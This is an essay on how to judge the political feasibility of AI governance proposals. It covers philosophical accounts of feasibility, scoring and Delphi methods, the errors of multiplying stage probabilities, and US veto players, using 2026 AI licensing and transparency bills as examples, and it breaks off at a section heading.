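# Judging the political feasibility of AI governance proposals

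## What does it mean to call an AI proposal politically feasible?

Political feasibility is the likelihood that a government will adopt a proposal and carry it out if somebody seriously tries to make this happen. People who work on AI governance, meaning the laws and institutions through which governments oversee AI, constantly judge feasibility, because they choose which bills to draft, support or leave alone based partly on what they think can pass. Policy analysts debated the idea in the 1970s and political philosophers returned to it in the 2000s, mostly because both groups had noticed how easily people say "politically infeasible" without meaning anything definite.

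The phrase "politically feasible" can cover a lot, as a bill from the end of 2026 shows. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written just afterward, describes it as a full licensing regime in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced AI model and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the testing.

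Congress might never pass it. Earlier that autumn, Senate majority leader John Thune was working with Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would also have let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

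Congress might also pass the MONITOR Act without the approval requirement, so that developers only had to file reports. The extent of the government's blocking power was still undecided in the Thune talks. Even if Congress passed the bill intact, the regulator might never refuse a model because it lacked the staff, money or nerve. Delay can do similar damage. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a rival House draft, would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem given the pace of AI. Counting votes would reveal only the first of these failures.

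### The kinds of rule in dispute

Licensing means nobody may train or release a model without government approval. A transparency bill requires less of developers, who must publish their safety plans and report incidents but need no permission to release a model. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, was mainly a transparency bill. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements include model cards (documents that describe a model), risk-management frameworks and incident reports, as well as independent audits.

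A compute threshold limits a rule to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, such as 10^26. The aim is usually to cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and exempt all others.

Export controls restrict what companies may sell abroad, which in AI chiefly means the specialised chips used to train and run large models. These controls, too, can fail after enactment. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company named Megaspeed.

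Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The federal rule can be strict or lenient, and negotiators often pair preemption with other provisions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft that did so, and the Thune draft combined an override of state AI laws with the power to block models.

### Feasibility and its neighbours

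Most definitions of political feasibility cover both adoption and implementation. *Exploring the notion of political feasibility in environmental policy* (Skodvin, 2007) uses the political scientist Webber's 1985 definition, the relative likelihood that governments could adopt and implement a proposal, or some modification of it, in a way that solves or eases the problem. The inclusion of modified proposals matters a good deal for AI bills. If a licensing bill becomes a reporting bill in the Senate, whether the proposal succeeded depends on what it was meant to achieve. An analyst who has not settled that beforehand can claim to have been right either way.

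Political feasibility is distinct from desirability, technical possibility and legality. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, treats feasibility and desirability as independent inputs to a decision. A proposal that is unlikely to succeed can be worth pursuing if success would do enough good, and one that is almost certain to succeed may not be worth the effort. A regulator may have excellent tests for dangerous models but no votes behind it, or may have the votes before any tests exist. Similarly, a constitutional bill can have no supporters, and a court can strike down a popular statute. Legal weakness does lower feasibility when it threatens implementation, as it might under the Thune draft, which would have let a company contest a blocked release in federal court.

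Political cost is the concept people most often mistake for feasibility. Some philosophers have defined the feasible as whatever one can achieve without undue cost. Southwood rejects this definition in *The feasibility issue*. Whether something would be extremely costly and whether anyone could do it seem to be different questions, and a costly option should still be considered if every alternative costs more. A senator who says that licensing "isn't feasible" may mean that voting for it would lose her some donors. That political cost is worth knowing about, but it is different from infeasibility.

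### Naming the constraint

In *On the Notion of Political Feasibility*, Majone (1975) observed that economic and technical infeasibility have reasonably clear meanings because the analyst can point to the constraint a plan violates, whereas people use "political feasibility" much more loosely. He wanted analysts always to be ready to restate a verdict of infeasibility in terms of the specific political constraints at work. Skodvin quotes him as defining a constraint as any feature of the environment that can affect policy results and that the policy maker does not control. A policy is feasible insofar as it satisfies all such constraints.

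*The Role of Constraints in Policy Analysis* (Majone, 1974) begins with an analogy to mathematical proofs that certain problems have no solution. Those proofs are valuable because they specify which tools are allowed. For example, no one can trisect every angle with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but it becomes possible if the ruler has two marks on it. The claim that "Congress won't do it" doesn't specify what constraints it assumes, so nobody can tell what would have to change.

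One of Majone's three groups of political constraints is the limited stock of political resources, such as votes, money, goodwill and leaders' time. An AI bill can fail because lawmakers use these resources on another bill, even if nobody sees the two bills as opposed. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a markup (the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it) before the August 2026 recess, saying that he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin 2017) uses the term "co-feasible" for actions that can all be carried out together, which may not be possible even when each is feasible alone.

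Another group concerns who gains and who loses. Skodvin traces the standard argument to the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who pointed out in 1975 that a small, intensely interested group can outweigh a large majority whose members each gain only a little. But to stop a policy, an industry that would lose badly also needs decision-makers who will take up its case and whose votes can change the result. When Norway introduced a tax on carbon dioxide, its mainland energy-intensive industries won an exemption, while the offshore petroleum sector had to accept a rising burden throughout the 1990s, despite mattering far more to the economy.

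It would be a mistake to infer AI companies' position on licensing from how much it would cost them. The costs would fall on a handful of frontier developers and the benefits on everybody, so one might expect those developers to oppose it. Yet Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that the biggest AI companies were clamouring for regulation. He has a bill to promote, however, and a company may want regulation without wanting licensing.

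The remaining group is the institutional framework, which includes committee jurisdictions, the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, the president's veto, and the powers of the agency that would run the scheme. Which of these are constraints depends on who is acting. For example, a lone senator has to work within the 60-vote rule, but a Senate majority can choose to change it.

### Two tests

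Majone's demand produces a list of obstacles but no judgment of how serious they are. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's 2012 philosophy paper, *Political Feasibility*, offers a way to grade them. It starts from the rough idea that something is feasible if we could actually bring it about, and splits that idea into two tests, which Hamlin reproduces in full.

Under the binary test, an outcome is feasible only if the agent's attempt to bring it about doesn't conflict with a hard constraint, meaning one that no one can overcome. Hard constraints include logic and the laws of nature. Lawford-Smith adds temporary limits, such as the absolute size of a budget or a workforce, so a statute that ordered five inspectors to test ten thousand models within a week would fail.

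The scalar test is a matter of degree. One outcome is more feasible than another if it is more probable, given the soft constraints, that the agent who tries for it will succeed. Soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural facts that make success less likely without ruling it out. In her own paper Lawford-Smith writes the two ideas as formulas:

BF(O) if and only if there is an action A such that P(O | A) > 0

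SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Here O is the outcome, and P(O | A) is the probability of O given that an agent takes action A. By the first line, an outcome is feasible in the binary sense if some available action gives it any chance of happening. By the second, its degree of feasibility is its probability under the best available action. She suggests judging whether a window can break by considering what happens when someone throws a brick at it, not when someone stares at it. For a bill, the best action would be a competent, well-funded campaign at a good moment, so the failure of a half-hearted campaign is only weak evidence that the bill is infeasible.

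She thinks the scalar test is the useful one in nearly all cases, since hardly any serious proposal breaks a law of nature. I think this is right for legislation. Wiens, in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, disagrees in part. When the president of Nigeria said that 2017 was "not feasible" as a start date for an African free trade regime, he was giving a yes-or-no answer on political and economic grounds, not claiming that the date was logically impossible.

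### If they tried

Both tests assume that the agent tries, because judging feasibility by likelihood alone gives silly results. In one of Southwood's examples, Australia is almost certain not to invade Tuvalu, but it easily could. He and Geoffrey Brennan therefore proposed in 2007 that an outcome is feasible for an agent who would be reasonably likely to achieve it if they tried. By that standard, the Australian government can feasibly process refugees onshore, though it is strongly disposed not to, but it cannot feasibly eradicate recreational drug use, however hard it tries.

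Some invented numbers show how far the two measures can part. Suppose that a bill cannot pass without a serious push, so that

P(success) = P(push) × P(success | push).

Suppose one bill has a 5% chance of getting a push from advocates and a 60% chance of succeeding if it does, which gives it a 3% chance overall. A second bill is certain to get its push and has a 20% chance of succeeding. A forecaster should bet on the second bill. An advocate who could supply the missing push should look harder at the first, because its feasibility, meaning its chance of success if it gets the push, is three times as high.

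Lawford-Smith makes this assumption because she thinks a person's unwillingness to do something should not excuse them from a duty to do it. But she excludes only the agent's own motivation. Other people's motivation is part of the agent's situation and counts as a soft constraint like any other.

Wiens objects that this leaves out whatever stops people from trying. Ordinary claims about feasibility are often about such obstacles, which include more than laziness and bad faith. Well-meaning agents may hold back because the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will cooperate. He suggests that this is why international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars. A legislator who would gladly vote for licensing as part of a majority of 60, but not as one of only 12 supporters, is in the same position.

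Wiens bases his alternative on the production possibility frontier from economics, which marks the combinations of goods that an economy can produce from its labour, capital and materials. He adds technology, institutions (including the number of points at which someone can veto a decision) and motivation to the inputs, so political will counts as a resource that can run short. An outcome is feasible only if people could reach it with the resources they have, or with those they could gain by converting one kind into another, as when a government uses its institutions to build public support.

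Wiens's account gives only a necessary condition for feasibility. Southwood points out that if the condition were also sufficient, winning ten lotteries in a day would be feasible. Southwood also notes that Wiens explains motivational resources by people's capacity to be motivated, which is close to what needed explaining. But one of Southwood's examples supports Wiens on the main point. A champion swimmer with a pathological fear of jellyfish cannot bring himself to enter the water where someone is drowning. He would succeed if he tried, yet to many people it seems wrong to conclude that the rescue is feasible for him.

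### "Congress would never pass licensing"

People say this sentence often, and what it amounts to depends on the account.

By Majone's standard, the claim that an AI bill is politically infeasible is incomplete until the speaker names the obstacle. The speaker might say that the bill is short of 60 votes in the Senate, that a committee chair will not schedule it, or that the companies it covers will defeat it. These are different claims, and each can be checked.

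By the binary test it is false. No hard constraint prevents Congress from passing a licensing law.

On the conditional account, feasibility depends on who is trying. If the agent is Congress, licensing is highly feasible, because a Congress that tried to pass a bill would nearly always pass it. A speaker who calls licensing infeasible is then reporting only that Congress refuses to pass it. It is also doubtful that 535 legislators form an agent that can try at all. Southwood warns that even if every member of a group could do their part, they might not be able to act together. If the agent is Schiff, with his staff and allies, the other members' reluctance lowers his probability of success, perhaps by a lot. An adviser needs this second version. *Making sense of feasibility constraints*, a later paper, makes the related criticism that both camps assess feasibility from outside, while a person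 deciding what to do has to assess it from her own position.

For Wiens, Congress's reluctance counts in judging feasibility, whoever is asking. Saying that Congress will "never" act would then mean that no resources within reach could make it willing to, which is a very strong claim. Some reluctance comes from not knowing enough about AI, which briefings can easily fix. Schiff, who had spent four years learning about AI from experts and companies, wrote that he was not sure everyone in Congress had done the same. Settled conviction is harder to change, and people disagree about how far advocates can change it.

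The events of late 2026 are evidence against "never" in any of these senses. By December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and Senate Majority Leader Thune had himself negotiated over such a power. These events are much weaker evidence against "not soon", because only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties, with a single Republican among them, and Thune's talks had stalled.

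A better sentence would name the agent, the version of the bill, the period and the obstacle: "Schiff and his allies are unlikely to get the Senate to pass a bill with mandatory pre-release approval in the next two years, because they cannot find 60 votes." That claim may be wrong, but someone can check it by counting the votes. Estimating its probability is a further task, for which the policy scientist Yehezkel Dror proposed methods of prediction.

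## How can feasibility be estimated step by step?

Dror's *The Prediction of Political Feasibility* (RAND Corporation, 1969) defines feasibility in three connected ways: an actor's ability to influence and carry out policies, a probability distribution for each policy alternative, and the range of alternatives open at a given time. An adviser to Senator Schiff would ask how much Schiff and his allies can change, and how likely the MONITOR Act is to pass intact, pass as a reporting law, or die. The adviser would also ask which versions have any chance before the 2028 election.

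According to Dror, the answers depend on the main actors' capacities and intentions, public opinion and similar pressures, how the actors interact, and the rules they work under. Nobody can weigh all of this at once, so analysts split the judgment into smaller ones and then combine them. The arithmetic used to combine them can produce a badly wrong estimate.

### Listing the actors

In 1972 the political scientist Arnold Meltsner gave analysts a checklist with five headings: actors, motivations, beliefs, resources and sites. For an AI bill, the actors should be particular people and organisations, such as a committee chair or a trade association, rather than "Congress" or "industry". Motivations are what each actor wants, such as re-election, revenue or fewer disasters. Beliefs are what they think is true about AI and the bill. Resources include votes, money, expertise, staff and access.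 Sites are where decisions are made, such as a committee room, the floor of a chamber, a governor's desk, an agency or a court.

The headings separate things that are easy to confuse, such as what actors want and what they believe. Two senators may both want American companies to stay ahead, yet vote differently because only one of them believes that incident reports would slow those companies down. Resources and sites also need separate entries, because money is of limited use to actors at a site where they have no vote, unless they can use it to persuade someone who does.

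Charles Cameron, a political scientist at Princeton, teaches a similar list in *The Four I's*: issues, interests, institutions and information. He warns that what outsiders call one issue is often dozens to the people involved. "Climate change" covers fuel standards, carbon taxes, building codes and retraining for coal miners, each with its own players. "AI regulation" should be broken down the same way, since chip exporters have a lot at stake in export controls and perhaps nothing in a bill about model cards.

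*Enhancing the use of stakeholder analysis for policy implementation research* notes that stakeholders' interests and positions can be straightforward to find out, while their power is more complex to assess. For example, a company may state its position in a letter to a committee, but an analyst has to guess whether the letter would change a senator's vote. Every method that puts a number on power relies on this kind of guess.

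### Following a proposal through its stages

Webber's *Analyzing Political Feasibility* (1986) calls this kind of work political scientists' unique contribution to policy analysis. It includes updating the list of actors as a proposal moves, and Cameron's chapter shows how much they can change between stages. Legislators, the president, companies and interest groups dominate while a statute is being made. Agency staff, White House officials and judges get involved when the agency turns the statute into detailed regulations. A trade association that loses in Congress can still comment on the draft rules, lobby over the agency's budget, and sue.

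A regulation doesn't need a new vote in Congress, but it faces other hurdles. *Policy Analysis, Political Analysis, and the Toolbox*, another of Cameron's chapters, puts the reader in the place of Arne Duncan, education secretary under President Obama, who is considering a rule to cut off federal student loans at colleges whose graduates regularly fail to find jobs. He has to ask whether he has the legal authority to issue the rule, whether the White House will approve it, whether it will survive the inevitable lawsuit, and whether Congress will pass a law reversing it.

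Cameron then asks whether Congress will fund enforcement, whether the department's staff can carry it out, and what happens if a later secretary comes from the for-profit college industry. He calls these questions of "political sustainability" and uses "political feasibility" only for getting a rule adopted. If feasibility is defined to include implementation as well as adoption, at least the enforcement questions belong under it. The label matters little as long as the analyst asks the questions, which also apply to an AI regulator that must one day refuse permission to a large company.

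### Turning the list into a score

To help a client decide whether to back the bill, an analyst can turn these notes into a number using PRINCE, a system that the political scientists William Coplin and Michael O'Leary developed in the 1970s. The name stands for probe, interact, calculate and execute. *Political analysis through the Prince system* (Coplin and O'Leary, 1983) presents the method in a form designed for teaching.

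GovLoop's *How Do You Analyze Stakeholders?* describes the calculation as it stood in their 1976 book. The analyst rates each actor's position from −3 (strong opposition) to +3 (strong support). Power and salience, meaning how much the actor cares, each run from 0 to 3. The score is the sum of the products:

score = Σ (position × power × salience)

The book's example is a family whose members want different things, and a visit to Grandma ranks first by total score. So the score was originally used to rank rival issues on an agenda, not to estimate the probability that anything would happen.

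The table shows invented scores for two bills in an imaginary state legislature. The scores use a wider scale, with positions from −5 to +5 and power and priority (another word for salience) from 1 to 5.

| Actor | Transparency bill | Licensing bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative leaders | +3 × 4 × 2 = +24 | +1 × 4 × 2 = +8 |
| Safety groups | +5 × 1 × 5 = +25 | +5 × 1 × 5 = +25 |
| Large developer | +1 × 4 × 3 = +12 | −2 × 4 × 4 = −32 |
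| Trade body | −3 × 3 × 4 = −36 | −5 × 3 × 5 = −75 |
| Governor | +1 × 5 × 2 = +10 | −1 × 5 × 3 = −15 |
| Sum | +35 | −89 |
| Share in support | 71/107 = 66% | 33/155 = 21% |

The last row is the sum of the positive products divided by the sum of all the products, ignoring their signs. It measures the share of the weighted pressure that favors the bill. This share is not a probability, so there is no reason to expect bills with a 66% share to pass two times out of three.

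The table is still useful for comparing the two columns. The developer accounts for the largest difference, 44 points, followed by the trade body with 39. Legislative leaders account for only 16. An advocate who wants to move from a transparency bill towards licensing should therefore find out what would keep the developer from turning hostile before spending more time with the leaders.

However, these percentages can change substantially with the analyst's choices, even when nothing in the legislature has changed. If the analyst rates the trade body's power at 5 instead of 3, support for the transparency bill falls from 66% to 54%. If the analyst lists the safety groups as four organisations with the same ratings instead of as a single bloc, support rises from 66% to 80%.

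### Why a good score can hide a veto

A more serious problem is that addition lets support in one place offset opposition in another. If the governor turns mildly against the transparency bill, from +1 to −1, the share in support drops to 57%, which still looks healthy, but the governor vetoes the bill. If the governor stays at +1 and the safety groups drop out instead, the share drops to 56%. The score falls by nearly the same amount in both cases, although the bill might well pass without the groups and could survive the veto only if the legislature overrode it.

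New York City's plan for congestion pricing, a charge on vehicles entering lower Manhattan at busy times, failed in this way in 2008. According to *Policy Analysis, Political Analysis, and the Toolbox*, voters in the city and the state favoured the plan by about two to one, and Mayor Michael Bloomberg and a broad coalition of businesses and environmentalists also supported it. Almost any way of adding up support and opposition would have favoured the plan. But the city needed a state law, and some drivers in nearby suburban neighbourhoods objected. The speaker of the state assembly, Sheldon Silver, refused to hold a vote in order to protect the legislators who represented those drivers.

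The remedy is to leave veto players (the people whose agreement the law requires) out of the sum and assess each one separately. A score can then help assess everyone else, including those who might persuade a veto player to agree.

Estimates of feasibility made with software can still be biased. PolicyMaker, a program that advisers have used on health reforms in Mexico and several other countries, calculates a feasibility index for a policy. According to Polimap's *Important Notes about PolicyMaker 5*, the index depends on how many players have mobilised on each side, how much power each has, and how strongly each is committed. The notes warn of bias from the analyst's values and the client's, and tell users: "Do not confuse your completed analysis with reality." A better reason to use such a program than its index is that it can store dated copies of an analysis and compare the expected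 effects of a strategy with the observed ones, a record that most people who judge feasibility in their heads don't keep.

### Why multiplying the stages misleads

Stage-by-stage analysis invites a different error. Suppose a bill must get through a committee, two chambers, a governor and an agency that has to enforce it. An analyst gives it a 60% chance at each stage and multiplies:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08

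The 8% estimate is valid only if the stages are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds of success at the next. In politics they seldom are, because an election result or a frightening accident affects the committee, the chambers and the governor alike.

Suppose, then, that the political climate is favourable half of the time, when the bill has a 90% chance at every stage, and unfavourable the other half, when it has only 30%. At any single stage the average is still 60%. The chance of clearing all five is now

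½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.295 + 0.001 ≈ 0.30

This probability is almost four times as high as before, though the estimate for each stage is unchanged. Nearly all of it comes from the favourable climate, where the bill has a 59% chance, compared with about 0.25% in the unfavourable one.

An analyst can multiply the probabilities for each stage if each one is the chance that the bill passes that stage given that it has passed all the earlier ones. In the example, those chances are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, and their product is about 30%. The chances rise because each success is evidence that the climate is favourable. If an adviser asks experts "Will the Senate pass it?" and "Will the House pass it?" as separate questions, she cannot multiply their answers.

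The number of stages is also partly the analyst's choice. Someone who divides the same path into ten steps and still gives each one a 60% chance will get an overall estimate of 0.6%.

Stages can also depend on each other in the opposite way, when a compromise that gets a bill through one stage makes it fail at another. *The Four I's* gives the example of the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which extended American public health insurance for the elderly to cover the costs of severe illness. New taxes were politically unacceptable under President Reagan, so the act's designers charged better-off pensioners a premium. Congress passed the act with huge majorities. Those pensioners were furious when they discovered the premium, the poorer ones who gained from the act did not defend it, and Congress repealed it by equally large majorities less than 18 months later. An AI bill could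 fail in a similar way if its sponsors won votes by cutting the regulator's budget, because the cuts would make enforcement less likely.

One way to deal with shared causes is to forecast them first. Coplin and O'Leary's later commercial system for rating political risk to investors does this. As the PRS Group's *PRS Methodology* (2014) describes it, specialists name the three governments most likely to be in power in a country after 18 months and after five years, give each a probability, and forecast the risks to business under each. For an AI bill, an analyst could similarly list the possible results of the next election, estimate the bill's chances under each, and average those chances, weighted by the probability of each result. Dror (1970), in *Alternative Domestic Politics Futures (ADPF)*, proposed using cross-impact analysis for political futures. In this technique, the analyst asks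 how much each event would change the chances of the others.

### Asking a panel of experts

Dror proposed using the Delphi method to estimate the probabilities. Experts fill in a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, so that they can learn from one another without deferring to the most forceful speaker. He sketched three schemes for applying the method to political feasibility, to help a policymaker deal with time spans, probabilities, and combinations of conditions and assumptions. The conditions matter because, as the five-stage example shows, an expert may think licensing very unlikely under one Congress and quite likely after a disaster, and a single overall figure hides this difference.

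*Political Science Tools for Assessing Feasibility and Sustainability of Reforms* (Wimmer, de Soysa and Wagner, 2003), written for the evaluation office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), suggests a practical version. The IMF lends to governments that promise economic reforms, but many don't carry them out. The paper recommends a panel of at least 15 experts and at least three rounds. The panel would judge the prospects of reform under current trends, then the political effects of the reform itself, and then the likelihood of several scenarios and the chances of reform in each.

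They thought only some cases deserved this much work. The Fund would do a basic stakeholder analysis for every programme. Where there was more doubt, it would add an institutional analysis of which branches of government could block or carry out the reform, and whether their staff were capable of the work. It would use the Delphi for the most contested cases. If the tools gave different answers, analysts were to look for new evidence until they could explain the difference. This is sensible advice for AI bills too. A strong stakeholder score alongside a hostile committee chair is a reason to investigate the chair rather than average the two findings, which would hide the conflict between them.

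A policy Delphi is meant to bring out disagreements about policy options and the reasons for them, without seeking consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports one on the future of AI governance in Europe, run in mid-2024. The researchers invited 203 people from European institutions, universities, think tanks and industry. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, 29 different people in all. Industry contributed two replies to the first round and one to the second.

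In the first round, the experts rated several statements on two five-point scales, one for how likely the statement was and one for how desirable. One statement was that treaties or international bodies would have established robust global AI governance by the end of the decade. Of those who answered, 86% called this desirable or very desirable, and 28% called it likely or very likely. Ojanen and colleagues found a similar gap for citizens' participation in AI governance, and concluded that experts tend to see the most desirable policies as among the least feasible.

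The gap is plausible, but it rests on very small numbers, about 18 people out of 21 versus six out of 22. The 28% is also a share of the panel, not the probability the panel gave to global governance. More than a third chose the midpoint of the scale. Because an expert who ticks "unlikely" could mean 5% or 35%, a survey has to ask for probabilities directly to get them.

The design also left out the step that Dror's schemes depend on, in which experts revise their estimates after reading other people's arguments. In the second round the researchers referred only to general findings from the first, asked mostly new questions and admitted new experts. They did this to collect as wide a range of views as possible, which is reasonable for mapping disagreement but works poorly for forecasting.

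Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of company respondents may have made the panel more confident in formal regulation. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the European Union should keep relying on industry to regulate itself. The shortage is particularly damaging for a feasibility estimate because Dror's variables include the main actors' intentions, and the panel included almost nobody who could report on what AI companies intend.

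Policy Delphis are better at showing where a proposal is likely to get stuck. When asked what would keep European AI rules up to date, 84% of the panel rated enforcement resources as important, a higher share than for any feature of the legal text. In another policy Delphi, *Policy options to facilitate cancer genomic variant data sharing*, participants rated effectiveness and feasibility separately. Options that required action by Congress scored well on effectiveness but below zero on feasibility. The overall score hid this difference, just as a PRINCE total can hide a governor's stance.

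### An instrument for scoring AI bills

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, July 2026) presents a newer tool that scores AI proposals automatically. A user gives it the text of a bill, and it returns a summary, relevant excerpts, and a chart of how strongly the text bears on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each goal has a weighted rubric. Under safety and security, for example, provisions on testing and evaluation count for 25% and protections for whistleblowers for 10%.

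The team built it by interviewing 24 experts and calibrating a model on 91 policies they considered representative. They then tried it on 883 American government documents from a Georgetown University database and spot-checked its classifications against the database's tags.

Carvão and colleagues state that their scoring method rates a policy's relevance and alignment, not whether it would be effective or desirable. The method does not measure feasibility either, since none of its five goals concerns votes, opponents or an agency's capacity. A licensing bill with no sponsors could get an excellent score for safety. Several of the experts they interviewed pointed out that a statute's text gives an incomplete picture of its effects, which also depend on funding and years of enforcement. One wanted every rubric to include a line on enforcement.

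The instrument can help earlier in a feasibility estimate. Bills change as they move through the legislature, and a staff member who scored successive drafts could see which provisions had shrunk. She might then revise her list of supporters and opponents, though the instrument cannot identify them.

The experts interviewed said that the rubric weights felt too abstract to criticise as numbers, so the team asked them whether the individual items and their order made sense, and adjusted the weights partly by text analysis. This difficulty applies to all the scoring methods. People who know a subject well may be unable to say whether an item deserves a weight of 15% or 25%, and there is no reason to think they do better when they rate a governor's power as 4 or 5.

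### Do any of these methods predict?

The evidence is thin, and the best of it concerns methods that most policy advisers don't use. *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, a commentary in the journal *European Union Politics*, called comparative tests of predictive accuracy "exceptionally rare in political science". The tests it discussed compared several formal models on the same European Union decisions.

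A simple one, the compromise model, has done well. It predicts that the outcome will be the average of what the actors want, weighted by their power and by how much they care:

predicted outcome = Σ (position × power × salience) / Σ (power × salience)

These are the same ratings that PRINCE uses, except that position now marks a point on a policy scale, such as how many months to delay a rule's start. Fabio Franchino and Camilla Mariotto confirmed the model's accuracy in *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms* (2021), which covers reforms made between 1997 and 2013. A model built on the formal decision rules also performed well once it accounted for how much the parties would lose by failing to agree, but it was more sensitive to errors in the data.

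That is somewhat reassuring for people who rate positions, power and salience, but the quality of the ratings matters a great deal. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, calls the compromise model the best available but finds that it makes "huge prediction errors" when the analyst takes each actor's power from its formal voting weight. An analyst who gave every US senator the same power score would also be equating power with formal voting weight.

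These tests also address a narrower question than an adviser usually has. The compromise model predicts the terms of a settlement and always produces one, but an adviser on a licensing bill mostly wants to know whether there will be a settlement at all. The model might average the positions of Schiff, Cruz and the companies and predict a moderate reporting law, when in fact no committee ever votes.

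The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who builds game-theoretic forecasting models, makes more ambitious claims. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) reports that his new model beat its competitors in most tests on European Union data, even though one critical variable varied in only nine of the cases. He calls these tests preliminary. *Judging Judgment* (2010) argues that certain models have outperformed expert judgment, and that the evidence includes hundreds of real-time forecasts in peer-reviewed publications. These are serious results, but they come from the model's inventor, and an adviser who uses a PRINCE table instead cannot assume it will be as accurate. Wimmer and colleagues were more doubtful. They thought game theory and statistics help analysts ask the right questions but may capture too little local detail to forecast particular cases.

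*Judging Judgment* is a reply to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose later research supports a less ambitious method: people state numerical probabilities, and someone checks them against what happens. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) reports that tournaments can improve accuracy, that some forecasters are consistently better than others, and that participants improve with practice, even on unique and complex events. Pooling many people's estimates also helps. This is the most useful result for AI policy because it doesn't require anyone to measure power correctly. Forecasters can still use the checklist and the stages to make sure they haven't overlooked someone important, such as the committee chair.

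None of these tests covered Meltsner's checklist, the PRINCE percentage or an AI bill. Even Coplin and O'Leary's commercial system takes its probabilities for future governments from the opinions of country specialists. An adviser can compare estimates such as "15% that Congress enacts mandatory pre-release approval by the end of 2028" with what happens, but she can't do the same with a PRINCE share of 21%, because it isn't a prediction she could check.

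## Who can block an AI bill in the United States?

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines veto players as the people and bodies that must agree before a law can change. The US Constitution creates three: the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their views move apart, but that adding one whose views fall between those of the existing players makes no difference.

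Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) explains how votes are decided within each chamber. If an analyst lines up the legislators by how strict a law they want, the result depends on the pivot, the legislator whose vote completes the required majority. In the House this is usually the median member. In the Senate it is the 60th senator, because 41 senators can filibuster a bill by refusing to let debate end. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so each chamber has a different pivot for an override. An adviser can therefore start by studying four or five legislators instead of all 535.

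### A worked example

Suppose every possible AI law lies on a line from 0 (current law) to 10 (very strict). The president's ideal law is at 2, the 60th senator's is at 3 and the median House member's is at 6. Each accepts a bill only if it is closer to their ideal than current law is.

The president's ideal is 2 steps from current law, so he will sign any bill less than 2 steps from his ideal, which means anything between 0 and 4. In general, a player with ideal *x* accepts bills between 0 and 2*x*:

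- President: 0 to 4
- 60th senator: 0 to 6
- House median: 0 to 12, which is the whole line

Only bills between 0 and 4 can pass. Suppose safety groups spend a year lobbying the Senate and move the 60th senator from 3 to 5. The senator will now accept anything up to 10, but the president still vetoes everything above 4, so the same bills can pass as before. If the groups had instead moved the president from 2 to 3, bills up to 6 could have passed. The senator's limit before the lobbying was also 6, so the groups would have to move both to pass anything above that.

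Which bill passes within the range depends on who gets to propose it. The median House member would choose one just under 4. A committee chair who wants a mild law, at 1, may still block a bill at 1 if the House can amend it up to 4, because 4 is three steps from his ideal and current law is only one.

A law at 4 would then be hard to revise, because the president and the 60th senator would want to weaken it, the House median would want to strengthen it, and each side could block the other. Advocates who accept a weak law as a first step are therefore betting that one of the pivots will change.

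The override slightly weakens the president's power to block bills. If the members whose votes complete a two-thirds majority in each chamber have their ideals at 2.5, they accept bills up to 5, so Congress can pass a bill between 4 and 5 over his veto.

Krehbiel's model gives political parties a small role, which other political scientists think is a mistake. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that majority-party leaders block floor votes on bills that would split their party, even bills that would pass. This seems important for AI, which divides both parties internally.

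### Committee chairs

The Speaker of the House sends each bill to the committees that cover its subjects, and most bills die there because no chair schedules a vote. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Neither had acted on it by September. When a bill goes to a second committee, a second chair can stall it, although the Speaker may set a time limit.

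Sponsors can sometimes draft around this problem. The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The draft also dealt with the workforce and with cybersecurity. A press release on Capitol Releases describes the July bill as an update of only the Commerce-focused portions. The whole draft would probably have gone to more committees. Something was lost in the cutting, however. The draft had protected whistleblowers from retaliation, while ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* complains that the new bill gives them no way to report a violation. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

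If a House committee chair refuses to advance a bill, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to force it out of committee. In the Senate, the majority leader can bring a bill to the floor without a committee's approval.

### Floor time and the dispute over a new committee

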